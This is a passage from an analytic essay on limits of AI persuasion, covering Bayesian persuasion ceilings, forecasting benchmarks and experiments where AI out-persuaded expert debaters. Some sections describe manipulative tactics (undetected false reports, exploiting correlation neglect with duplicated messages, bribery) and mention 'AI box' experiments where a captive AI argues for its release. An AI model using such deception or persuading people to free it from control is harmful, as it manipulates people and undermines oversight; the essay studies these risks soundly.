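A system could also manage with little practice if it could calculate the best argument. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) studies how difficult that calculation is.

Imagine a persuader who has a collection of facts and may choose which ones to reveal. The listener starts with some view of how likely a claim is, and updates it correctly on whatever the persuader reveals. The persuader wants a selection of facts for which

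P(claim | selected facts) ≥ threshold,

where the threshold is how probable the claim must seem before the listener will act on it. Wojtowicz's theorem is that deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed selection quickly, but that finding one is at least as hard as a large family of notorious problems, for which nobody has a method that is always fast. (A problem at least that hard is called NP-hard.) This may be why people are persuadable even when all the facts are public: they could follow the winning combination but have not found it themselves.

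Choosing which facts to reveal is difficult because facts change one another's meaning. Suppose the council's campaigner can reveal that a housing association will own the flats. This rules out a landlord who doubles the rents, but also a developer who pays for a new library. If every fact removes some reasons for opposing the flats and some for supporting them, the campaigner can't choose well by judging each fact on its own.

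Wojtowicz's published proof has a gap. It translates a known hard problem, exact cover, into a persuasion problem. Exact cover is the problem of deciding whether some of a given collection of sets together contain every item exactly once. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} have no exact cover, but revealing all three facts solves the translated persuasion problem. Every fact in the translation is consistent with the claim, so revealing more never hurts and the translated problem is easy.

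The theorem is still true, because another translation works. In it, each fact rules out several objections to the claim and one reason to believe it. With suitable probabilities and a suitable threshold, the persuader must rule out all the objections with a limited number of facts, which is another NP-hard problem, set cover.

The theorem concerns the worst case, the hardest collections of facts anyone could construct, so it does not imply that ordinary persuasion is hard. Wojtowicz gives an easy case that resembles a shop choosing which customer reviews to display. If the listener just averages the scores, the shop shows the highest ones. To beat a specialist, a system only needs a better selection than the specialist found, not the best possible one, and the specialist faces the same difficulty with less time to search.

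Faster searching would help little if a system had to try every possible selection of facts. With 30 facts there are about a billion selections, and each further fact doubles the number. A machine that checks a million times as many selections as a human team could therefore handle only about 20 more facts. Wojtowicz wrote that the computation required can grow exponentially in the worst case, so raw computing power would then be a poor way to become more persuasive.

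Wojtowicz's hardness result still stands, but that inference now has less support. NP-hardness alone does not imply exponential cost. Even if no method is always fast, the cost could grow faster than any power of the problem's size but slower than an exponential. The usual reason for expecting exponential growth was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of its algorithm for a problem with *n* variables as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), which falls in this intermediate range. The result therefore leaves open whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly.

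The algorithm doesn't help anyone choose facts for a leaflet either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it just tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

A more practical obstacle is that the theorem assumes the persuader knows the listener's beliefs. A persuader can check a selection of facts quickly only if they know how probable the listener would find the claim after hearing those facts. The campaigner doesn't know this about a retired voter, and has to either ask her, which takes a conversation, or rely on a simulated voter who may not think as she does. Even a system that could search every selection of facts instantly would need feedback from people to tell which was best.

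## Why each audience and issue has a limit

A system with enough feedback and computing power might learn to persuade every audience as well as anyone could, but the people in those audiences would still have their own beliefs and something to lose. This is the basis of the ceiling reply, that a system with every skill could persuade each audience up to its limit but could not raise that limit.

*Bayesian Persuasion*, by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), quantifies this intuition with a model of how often a persuader can get their way with a perfectly rational listener who knows what the persuader is doing.

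### The prosecutor and the judge

In the paper's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both start with a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge dislikes convicting the innocent exactly as much as acquitting the guilty, so her threshold for convicting is a 0.5 probability of guilt. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full outcome.

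Without an investigation, the judge always acquits, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose that, out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so when it points to guilt, she concludes that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

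The judge isn't being fooled. If she had acquitted everybody, she would have been right 70 times. With the investigation she is still right 70 times, because she convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. The investigation hasn't changed how often she is right, but it has given the prosecutor twice as many convictions as revealing the whole truth would have.

### Why the prosecutor can't get more than 60%

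A rational listener can't expect new evidence to move her in a particular direction. If the judge expected to be more convinced of guilt tomorrow, she should already be more convinced today. So her possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her prior. In the example, she has a 60% chance of ending at 0.5 and a 40% chance of ending at 0, which averages to her prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality imposes no other restriction on those beliefs.

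The limit follows in two lines. Let *q* be the probability that the judge ends up at or above her threshold. Her other possible beliefs can't be lower than zero, so her average belief is at least *q* × threshold. That average equals the prior, so *q* × threshold ≤ prior, and

ceiling = min(1, prior ÷ threshold).

For the prosecutor, this is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. He reaches it by leaving the judge only 50% sure of guilt whenever she convicts, which is the minimum she needs. If he left her 80% sure instead, he would win at most 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 38%, of cases.

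A judge who is only just convinced is easy to win back. If the defence speaks afterwards, the prosecutor may need to leave her belief in guilt at 0.6 instead of 0.5, which lowers his limit to 50%.

Working in stages doesn't get him past the limit. If he first raises her belief to 0.4 and then starts again from there, the first stage can succeed at most 75% of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.4) and the second at most 80% (0.4 ÷ 0.5), so his overall chance is still at most 60% (0.75 × 0.8). More generally, Azrieli and Das (2025) note in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that a series of messages gets a persuader no further with a rational listener than one well-designed message. A month of conversation would help only if it allowed the persuader to produce better evidence.

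### Three audiences and their ceilings

Suppose an energy company offers a tariff with cheap night rates, which saves some households money and costs others more. The company offers each household a check of its energy use, chooses what the check measures and reports the result honestly. As with the petition, the persuasive effect is the share of people who switch.

Each prior below is the probability that people in that audience give to the tariff saving them money, and for now each group is right on average.

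| Audience | Prior | Threshold | Switch after a fully accurate check | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired voters | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30% | 60% |
| Young renters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| Shopkeepers | 0.45 | 0.5 | 45% | 90% |
| Average of the three | | | 28% | 57% |

A system with perfect skill in every case would get exactly the figures in the last column. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if the persuader can send each listener a separate message, and each listener cares only about their own decision, the problem splits into a separate one for each listener. The best overall result is then the collection of the best separate results. A system that learns to persuade shopkeepers perfectly gains nothing among the renters, who would still think the tariff almost certainly doesn't suit them.

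If the claim were about a single fact, such as whether the company is about to go bankrupt, it would be true or false for all the retired voters at once. The 60% would then be the chance that one public message wins over the whole group, and the average effect would be the same.

The threshold depends on what people stand to lose. Suppose the company now requires retired voters to sign a ten-year contract, and a bad contract would cost them nine times as much as a good one would save. A retired voter signs only if she is at least nine times as likely to save money as to lose it, so her threshold is 0.9. The ceiling for retired voters falls from 60% to 33%, which lowers the average for the three audiences from 57% to 48%.

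Higher stakes also reduce how much persuasive skill can add. With a fully accurate check, 30% of the retired voters would sign in any case. A perfect persuader could raise that by 30 percentage points when the threshold was 0.5, but can now raise it by only about three.

These limits are exact because the model assumes a rational listener, a shared prior, a persuader committed to honest reporting, and fixed preferences. Real conversations often lack at least one of these.

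### When the persuader knows better

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, studied persuasion when the persuader and the audience openly start from different priors. They proved that a single formula, the same for every experiment, gives one side's belief after seeing the evidence from the other's. Disagreement therefore doesn't give the persuader "more ways" to persuade, but it does change how often the persuader expects to succeed.

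Suppose the retired voters put their chance of saving money at 0.3, but the company knows that the tariff would help half of them. With the threshold back at 0.5, the best check is the same as before. It is positive for every household that would save and for three in seven of those that wouldn't. Because more households would save, 71% of all households get a positive result and switch, instead of 60%. If the tariff would help only 10% of households, 49% would switch.

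The extreme cases matter more for the ceiling reply. If the tariff would help every retired voter, an accurate check would persuade all of them, however doubtful they were at first. If it would help none of them, the company could persuade at most 43%. For the same false claim, the limit is 11% among the renters and 82% among the shopkeepers. The limit is under 5% among retired voters facing the ten-year contract.

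The argument that persuasion has a limit for each audience and issue is strong when the persuader's claim is false and a lot is at stake, but weak when the claim is true and backed by good evidence. A system that knew more than its listeners could do very well by finding truths they doubted, but that knowledge would not help it much in getting rational people to make a ruinous mistake.

Alonso and Câmara also found that a persuader can exploit disagreement with somebody who is already on their side. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. He expects 1.7 and the politician expects only 1.1, so she thinks a pilot study that revealed the exact benefit would reduce his effort on average. Instead, she can run a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. He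 thinks there is a 40% chance that it is, but she thinks the chance is 10%. If the pilot rules out 1.5, his expectation rises to 1.83. She thinks there is a 90% chance of this, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. By the bureaucrat's own estimates, the average stays at 1.7, so she gains only if her estimates are better than his.

Alonso and Câmara assume that neither side starts out certain. If a listener gives a claim a prior probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, so the limit on persuading them of it is zero.

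### When the persuader can lie

Lying doesn't get a persuader past the ceiling. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game, including games in which the persuader can say anything without penalty. The listener can't tell when such a persuader is being honest, and so discounts whatever they say. If the prosecutor could announce "guilty" every time, the judge would learn nothing from the announcement and would acquit everybody.

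This is why persuaders often benefit from rules that bind them. American prosecutors have to disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and medical researchers have to register their trials in advance for a major journal to consider the results. A car buyer on a test drive can judge how the car handles without trusting the salesman.

The proof assumes that listeners understand how the persuader behaves. Suppose the retired voters believe the energy company's check is honest, but the company secretly marks every household as suitable. All of them switch, including the 70% who will lose money. An undetected lie can therefore remove the ceiling. If persuasion includes deception, this is a serious gap in the ceiling reply.

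The gap may close once the bills arrive, because people will give the company's next check much less weight. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's similar argument that people, unlike software, adapt to new exploits, and that society pushes back. The post answers with examples like Lenin and Napoleon. Both sides have a point, since a lie that people discover after a year may be enough to win one election but is no use for selling a second tariff.

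### Mistakes in reasoning

Real listeners also misjudge evidence, and different mistakes move the ceiling in different directions.

One common mistake is to react too little to evidence. Azrieli and Das describe a listener who moves only part of the way from her old belief to the one the evidence warrants. If a retired voter moves halfway, the company needs evidence that warrants 0.7 to bring her from 0.3 to 0.5, so its ceiling with a single message falls from 60% to 43%. For the ten-year contract, one message can't succeed at all, because even outright proof would take her only to 0.65. Three rounds of proof would take her to 0.65, 0.83 and then 0.91, which is enough.

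Repetition helps against this listener, though it wouldn't against a rational one. Even so, Azrieli and Das find that the persuader's power stays limited however many messages there are. With this particular mistake, the company can never get above the 60% it could reach with a rational voter. The voter's sluggish response to bad news helps the company, but not enough to make up for her sluggish response to good news.

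Base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to prior beliefs, can raise the ceiling. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes how the economists de Clippel and Zhang analyse such errors by extending Alonso and Câmara's work on differing priors. Suppose 30% of retired voters would save money, but every retired voter reasons as if her prior were 40%. With a single message, the ceiling rises from 60% to 77% for the ordinary tariff, but only from 33% to 35% for the ten-year contract.

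Correlation neglect is much more dangerous. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes it as treating each part of a combined signal as independent of the others. According to Azrieli and Das, Levy and colleagues proved in 2022 that a persuader can exploit this mistake to produce any pattern of beliefs.

For example, suppose the company's check comes out positive for every household that would save and for half of those that wouldn't. One positive result raises a retired voter's estimate of her chance of saving from 0.3 to 0.46, which isn't enough even for the ordinary tariff. The company then sends her the same result in five letters from five departments, and she counts each letter as a separate check. Each letter doubles the odds, so her estimate reaches 0.93 and she signs the ten-year contract. Since 65% of retired voters get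 a positive result, 65% sign, nearly twice the rational ceiling of 33%. If the check were almost uninformative, coming out positive for 95% of the households that wouldn't save, and the company sent 60 letters, more than 96% would sign.

Hardly anyone would read 60 letters without noticing that they were the same, but people may well make a milder version of the mistake when ten websites repeat one press release. It could also partly explain why persuaders who made more claims changed more minds in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Listeners may have treated the claims as separate evidence and forgotten that one persuader had picked them all. They may also just have learned a lot.

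Kamenica and Gentzkow give a reason to doubt that real audiences are fully rational. In their model of lobbying, a lobbyist facing a rational politician commissions either a study that reveals everything or no study. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if such studies are worth paying for, the intended audience may not be fully rational, lobbyists may be unable to commit to honest reporting, or the interests of lobbyists and politicians may differ from those in the model.

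### Changing what people want

A bribe isn't persuasion, and Kamenica and Gentzkow likewise class payment and coercion as incentives. A contributor to *My brush with superhuman persuasion* nevertheless concluded that the most effective form of persuasion is to bribe or blackmail people. In the model, a bribe lowers the threshold. If the company promises to cover any loss, a retired voter risks nothing by switching, so her threshold falls to zero and the ceiling rises to 100%.

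Talk can also change what people want. A retired voter might be convinced to care more about carbon emissions and so accept a greater risk of higher bills. If this lowered her threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, the ceiling would rise from 60% to 75%. At a threshold of 0.3, she would switch without any evidence about her bills.

The model holds preferences fixed, so it can't be used to estimate how much talk could change them. Talk would remove the limit on persuasion only if it could change people's preferences as much as the persuader needed. That seems plausible for a preference between two brands of coffee, but much less plausible for a parent's wish to keep their children safe.

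### Ten words and other narrow channels

The economist Bryan Caplan has said that not even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. The model supports this claim for a listener who thinks it extremely unlikely that he would be better off dead and would need to be almost certain of it before acting. The highest possible chance of persuading him is his prior divided by his threshold, which is tiny when the prior is tiny and the threshold is near 1. But Caplan was talking about himself, and the limit could be different for a person already in despair.

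Ten words also can't carry much evidence. To bring a retired voter from 0.3 to 0.9, the company needs evidence that is 21 times as likely to appear if the tariff would save her money as if it wouldn't. If the best leaflet it could print were only ten times as likely, she would reach 0.81 at most. Nobody would then sign the ten-year contract, and the ceiling would fall from 33% to zero. The same leaflet would be more than strong enough for the ordinary tariff, so a narrow channel matters most when the stakes are high.

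The forum writer who compared a word-limited AI to a chess program with half its pieces made a similar point without the mathematics. An AI could convince you in five minutes that 2 + 2 = 4, the writer thought, but not that you should kill your grandmother. The writer then set out five levels of persuasive ability:

1. worse than a reasonably good salesman
2. about as good as an ordinary person who really wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealership
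3. as good as the most charismatic leaders in history
4. "hypnotic", meaning much stronger than any human but still limited
5. able to make people do anything their bodies are capable of

The writer thought AI had already reached the lowest level, and would be surprised if it ever got beyond the weaker form of the fourth level. In that form, an AI is only as persuasive as a great leader, but it talks to huge numbers of people and adapts to each of them.

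The case for the fifth level is that every action has some brain state that would produce it, so the right sounds or words might bring that state about. Researchers who know an AI model's inner workings can already do something similar by designing innocent-looking inputs that force a particular output. The writer replied that a persuader learns very little about a listener's brain from a conversation, and can't put much information into it either. Two computers can show the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack designed for one will usually fail on the other.

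Prisoners have plenty of time and a strong motive to talk their way out but rarely can, which is everyday evidence for the writer's view. People who disagree sometimes cite the "AI box" experiments, in which a human playing a captive AI tried to persuade another person to release it. The writer gave these little weight because the participants knew they were emailing a human, not guarding a dangerous machine.

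Even the third level may depend heavily on the audience. Rasputin's influence depended on an isolated Tsarina who believed he could heal her son, and Steve Jobs's famous persuasiveness had little effect outside selling computers and phones. In the model's terms, such people may have found audiences whose priors were already close to their thresholds.

The argument from narrow channels fails when the channel widens. Someone who asks an AI for advice all day gives it time, personal information and trust. The writer conceded that an AI could gain a lot of power over people just by running a company or a government very well.

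### High ceilings and low ceilings

Every case has a ceiling, almost trivially, because nobody can persuade more than 100% of an audience. The ceilings are reassuring only if they are low, and the model doesn't imply that they are. Kamenica and Gentzkow concluded that "the scope for persuasion under rationality is large". The three audiences' average of 57% would be enough to win a referendum. If all three had a threshold of 0.9, the average would be 31%, and the referendum would fail.

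Intuitions about particular cases don't settle the matter either. In a short forum post, trevor1 guessed that some combination of 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important. This guess and Caplan's view could both be right, although they sound like opposites. People give up almost nothing by agreeing that animals matter, so the threshold might be 0.5, and a ceiling of 30% would then require a prior of only 0.15.

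Judging whether a particular ceiling is low requires knowing what the audience already believes and what it stands to lose, and in most cases nobody has measured either. Comparing persuaders gives a partial answer. AI systems did better than expert humans in the experiments Clark reported, so the experts had not reached the ceiling, at least in those cases.

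## Whether expert humans were already near the limit

A limit on how persuasive anyone can be prevents AI from becoming much more persuasive than people only if the best human persuaders are already near that limit. Both sides of the dispute can accept that every case has a limit and still disagree about how close skilled humans are to it.

### Irreducible error

The best-known argument that humans are near the limit comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess, at relatively few real-world mental tasks. In many other areas, they think people already perform close to the best possible, because chance gives the outcomes a high "irreducible error" that no amount of ability can remove.

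Narayanan and Kapoor name two such areas. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They are most confident about teams of humans with simple automated tools. They admit that the prediction isn't quite precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience.

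Forecasting shows what they mean by irreducible error. Suppose all the evidence available today gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

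If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 65% gets 0.2125 (lower is better). Perfect skill would improve the second forecaster's score by only about 1%.

The argument fits persuasion less well. Whether a particular retired voter signs a petition may depend on how she slept, which no persuader can foresee. But a persuasive effect is an average over many people, so most of that luck cancels out, and the average could still be much higher than any campaigner has discovered. Noise does make it hard to learn what works, because any single success may be a fluke. If anything, this is a reason to think that humans, who have time for only so many conversations, are still far from the limit.

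### Leaders who succeeded in one place

The sceptic who opened the forum thread on whether superhuman persuasion exists reached a similar conclusion by asking how much room different fields leave for skill. Noughts and crosses leaves almost none, medicine and law leave a fair amount, and in chess and mathematics a tiny group dominates everybody else. The sceptic thought that fields like chess are rare and usually have clear rules, little noise and an objective measure of success. Persuasion is noisy, and the people being persuaded resist.

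The sceptic also noted that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and knew of no good example of anyone who had done it repeatedly in different political environments. What people call political genius may often be a personality that happened to suit the moment.

The fact that politicians have succeeded in only one country is weaker evidence of narrow talent than it looks, because hardly any of them get to start again in another. The record would look much the same if some of them had a very general talent. If their talent really was narrow, that supports only the premise that persuasion is many skills, because a leader who could succeed in just one setting might still have been well short of what was possible there.

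One commenter responded by citing Lyndon Johnson, whose political talent seems extraordinary in Robert Caro's biography. Another argued that success in almost every field correlates with general intelligence, even among the most intelligent people, so most fields must leave plenty of room for skill. Someone replied that the correlation is not that strong, and that extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns where outcomes are hard to predict.

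The most useful reply distinguished mass persuasion from persuading individuals. Its writer agreed with the sceptic about mass persuasion, because a single message for everybody can use little more than a few facts about the average listener. But the writer expected AI to become significantly superhuman at persuading individuals, perhaps within five years, because people leave a lot of information about themselves online and have inconsistent preferences that an observant persuader could exploit. The writer guessed that somebody who knew you well enough could persuade you of more than you could persuade yourself.

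### Forecasting as a test

In July 2026, Scott Alexander suggested that progress in forecasting might show whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, since they made the same prediction about both. Alexander generally disagrees with them but had not found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He reasoned that if AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion too. If AI goes far beyond that level, people should expect the same in other skills. He thought the answer would be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

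So far, AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them. The forecasting site Metaculus runs regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. The bots trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

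Other comparisons are slightly more favourable to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

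However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that this compares steadily improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The company has a commercial interest in objecting, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

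By November, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a tie, but a steadily improving AI would also tie with humans as it passed their level. The change from 1.25 points to 0.26 is too small to show whether the bots are still gaining, so the forecasting test does not yet distinguish between the two views.

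Even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about persuasion. If bots stopped improving because elections are partly random, we would learn little about how far a good argument can move a retired voter. If bots far outperformed humans, that would weaken the general claim that humans are near the limit at messy tasks, but voters might still be hard to persuade.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI's main advantage in forecasting is the amount of research it can do. A system can do a week of de Neufville's work in half an hour. One bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. De Neufville once thought human judgment mattered more, but now suspects that people often rely on judgment because they don't have time for the analysis. AI had a similar advantage when researchers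 tested it against expert persuaders.

### The experiments with expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy issues. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

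The researchers recruited several groups of human opponents. One was made up of 132 ordinary online workers. Another came from a three-week knockout tournament, held beforehand to find naturally persuasive people. In the tournament, 1,154 people competed over 9,475 conversations, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to join the main experiment.

The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions everybody would argue for, so they had picked issues they expected to do well on. Finally, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

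The humans had good financial reasons to try. The best four in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which would have averaged £15 if they had been as persuasive as the AI. The debaters' bonus averaged about £8.50. The canvassers had no such bonus but earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
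|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid preparation, 25 practice conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

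To try to close the gap, the researchers invited the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have said instead.

After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by about a point, which the researchers could not distinguish from no improvement. The AI's 4.1-point lead over them in the table comes from a separate calculation for the coaching experiment, which put its lead over uncoached debaters at 6.0 points.

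Group averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each person in every group except the canvassers. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the returning debaters each had one from before coaching and one from after. None was higher than the AI's. The best persuader, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, four below the AI.

Those estimates pull each person's result towards the group average to avoid mistaking luck for skill. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 appeared to beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. If all the humans had been as good as the AI, about 16 would have appeared to do so by luck alone.

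The humans also performed very similarly. Within a group, the standard deviation between persuaders was only about 0.7 points, and the researchers could detect no differences among the uncoached debaters. The AI beat even the coached debaters by nearly six times that standard deviation, so the experts were alike because they shared some limit of their own, not because the audience could be moved no further. The human results alone might have suggested a ceiling of about 10 points, and the forum sceptic would have expected such similar results in a field with little room for skill.

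### Whether AI beat the specialists

The AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also divided the listeners in 14 ways, by demographics, politics and psychology, which gave 49 overlapping subgroups. The AI had a statistically significant lead of 3.3 to 9.0 points in 45 of them. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

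The lead was smaller among people who already leaned towards the position. It was 3.7 points for a listener at the 75th percentile of initial agreement and 8.7 points for one at the 25th. The researchers suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move up the scale.

These results come close to showing that AI was ahead of every specialist in this kind of case. However, each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, fewer than two per issue, so one who was superb on one issue and ordinary on the other nine wouldn't have stood out. Since the persuaders differed so little overall, it seems unlikely that anyone could match the AI on even one issue, but the experiments can't rule it out.

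A bigger gap in the evidence is that some of the best human persuaders were missing. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, similarly distinguishes the typical professional from the human peak, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics face to face. A debating champion is at the human peak in convincing debate judges, but not necessarily in persuading one doubtful stranger in a private chat.

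All the persuaders were also strangers to their listeners. In many real cases, the specialist is someone the audience knows, such as a patient's own doctor or a retired teacher who taught many of her neighbours' children. The experiments provide no evidence that AI would be more persuasive than these people.

### Speed and length

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders keep their replies to about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them.

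With the restriction, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The restricted AI's conversations had almost as many exchanges as the unrestricted AI's, so the unrestricted AI's lead hadn't come from keeping people talking for more turns.

Listeners also rated their partners afterwards. Restricting the AI lowered its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching the listener something by about 12 points each. Its ratings for being enjoyable and making people feel understood fell by about half as much, and it seemed more human to listeners. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

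As in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier work, the persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they detected no remaining difference between human and AI persuaders. In 71% of their conversations, the humans reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on information.

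But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, so they must have made between four and five per conversation after coaching. The restricted AI made 12 and only tied with them. In an analysis that included the restricted AI, humans were 1.4 points ahead of AI for the same number of claims, just short of statistical significance. The debaters may have chosen their facts better or used them more effectively.

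It also isn't clear why more claims should help. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities:

- Each claim adds a little evidence.
- A longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener.
- People take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

A commenter in the forum thread had suggested something like the last of these. A person who sends a 600-word answer seems trustworthy because writing it must have taken effort, but an AI can produce 600 words as easily as six.

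The limit on persuasion depends on which explanation is right. If people are treating length as a sign of effort or strength, they may learn to stop, and the AI's advantage would shrink. If each claim adds evidence, the limit depends on how many relevant facts exist and how many a person will read. If the list works by including the right argument for each person, a system has less need to work out which approach suits its audience. It can also give the retired voter the arguments aimed at renters and shopkeepers, and she can respond to whichever she cares about.

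None of these explanations requires the AI to have learned a separate skill for each audience. It apparently beat the experts through one advantage, supplying a lot of information quickly, which worked on every issue tested. This is good evidence for the aggregation argument's claim that a single system can out-persuade many different experts. But the system didn't acquire those experts' skills, so the result provides little evidence that AI can master skills that don't depend on information, such as putting a nervous customer at ease.

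The tie also leaves some support for the claim that humans are near the limit. Two very different persuaders, each limited to about 50 words every 90 seconds, had nearly the same effect, perhaps because not much more is possible under that limit. But the similarity could be a coincidence, because the AI was following a strategy suited to long messages and might have done better with one designed for short ones.

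Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that limited human speed is irrelevant in most areas because few tasks require fast reactions or long, rapid calculations. But writing speed turned out to matter a great deal for persuading by text. Their prediction does allow for teams and simple tools, which might make up much of the difference. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word reply takes more than eight minutes to write. Six debaters writing different paragraphs at once could produce one in the time one debater took to write 54 words. A single debater with a folder of prepared paragraphs could be even faster.

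The experiments didn't allow either method. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the experiments don't show how the AI would have done against the kind of well-equipped team Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's advantage extended from opinions to behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, the firm that had supplied the canvassers and had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with one of the firm's canvassers or with an AI, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

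The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with a conversation about something unrelated, and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The AI's lead was 14.7p, which is a larger share of the scale than any of its leads on policy. (Clark gave 10.8 because the newsletter covered an earlier version of the paper.) More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

The canvassers were arguing for a cause their firm knew well, but they were used to meeting people and couldn't use a friendly face or tone of voice in a text chat. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI would raise more money than they would on a doorstep.

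The AI also used a different approach from the one in the policy experiments. The researchers instructed it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because earlier research had found that such facts help get people to act. The AI still relied on information, but the researchers had chosen what kind, whereas the aggregation argument requires a system that can make that choice itself.

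Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about. The largest differences were in helping people plan how they would act and in getting them to agree to small steps first. The AI may have been better at all seven, but people who have just been persuaded may also rate their persuader highly on everything.

### The lead after several months

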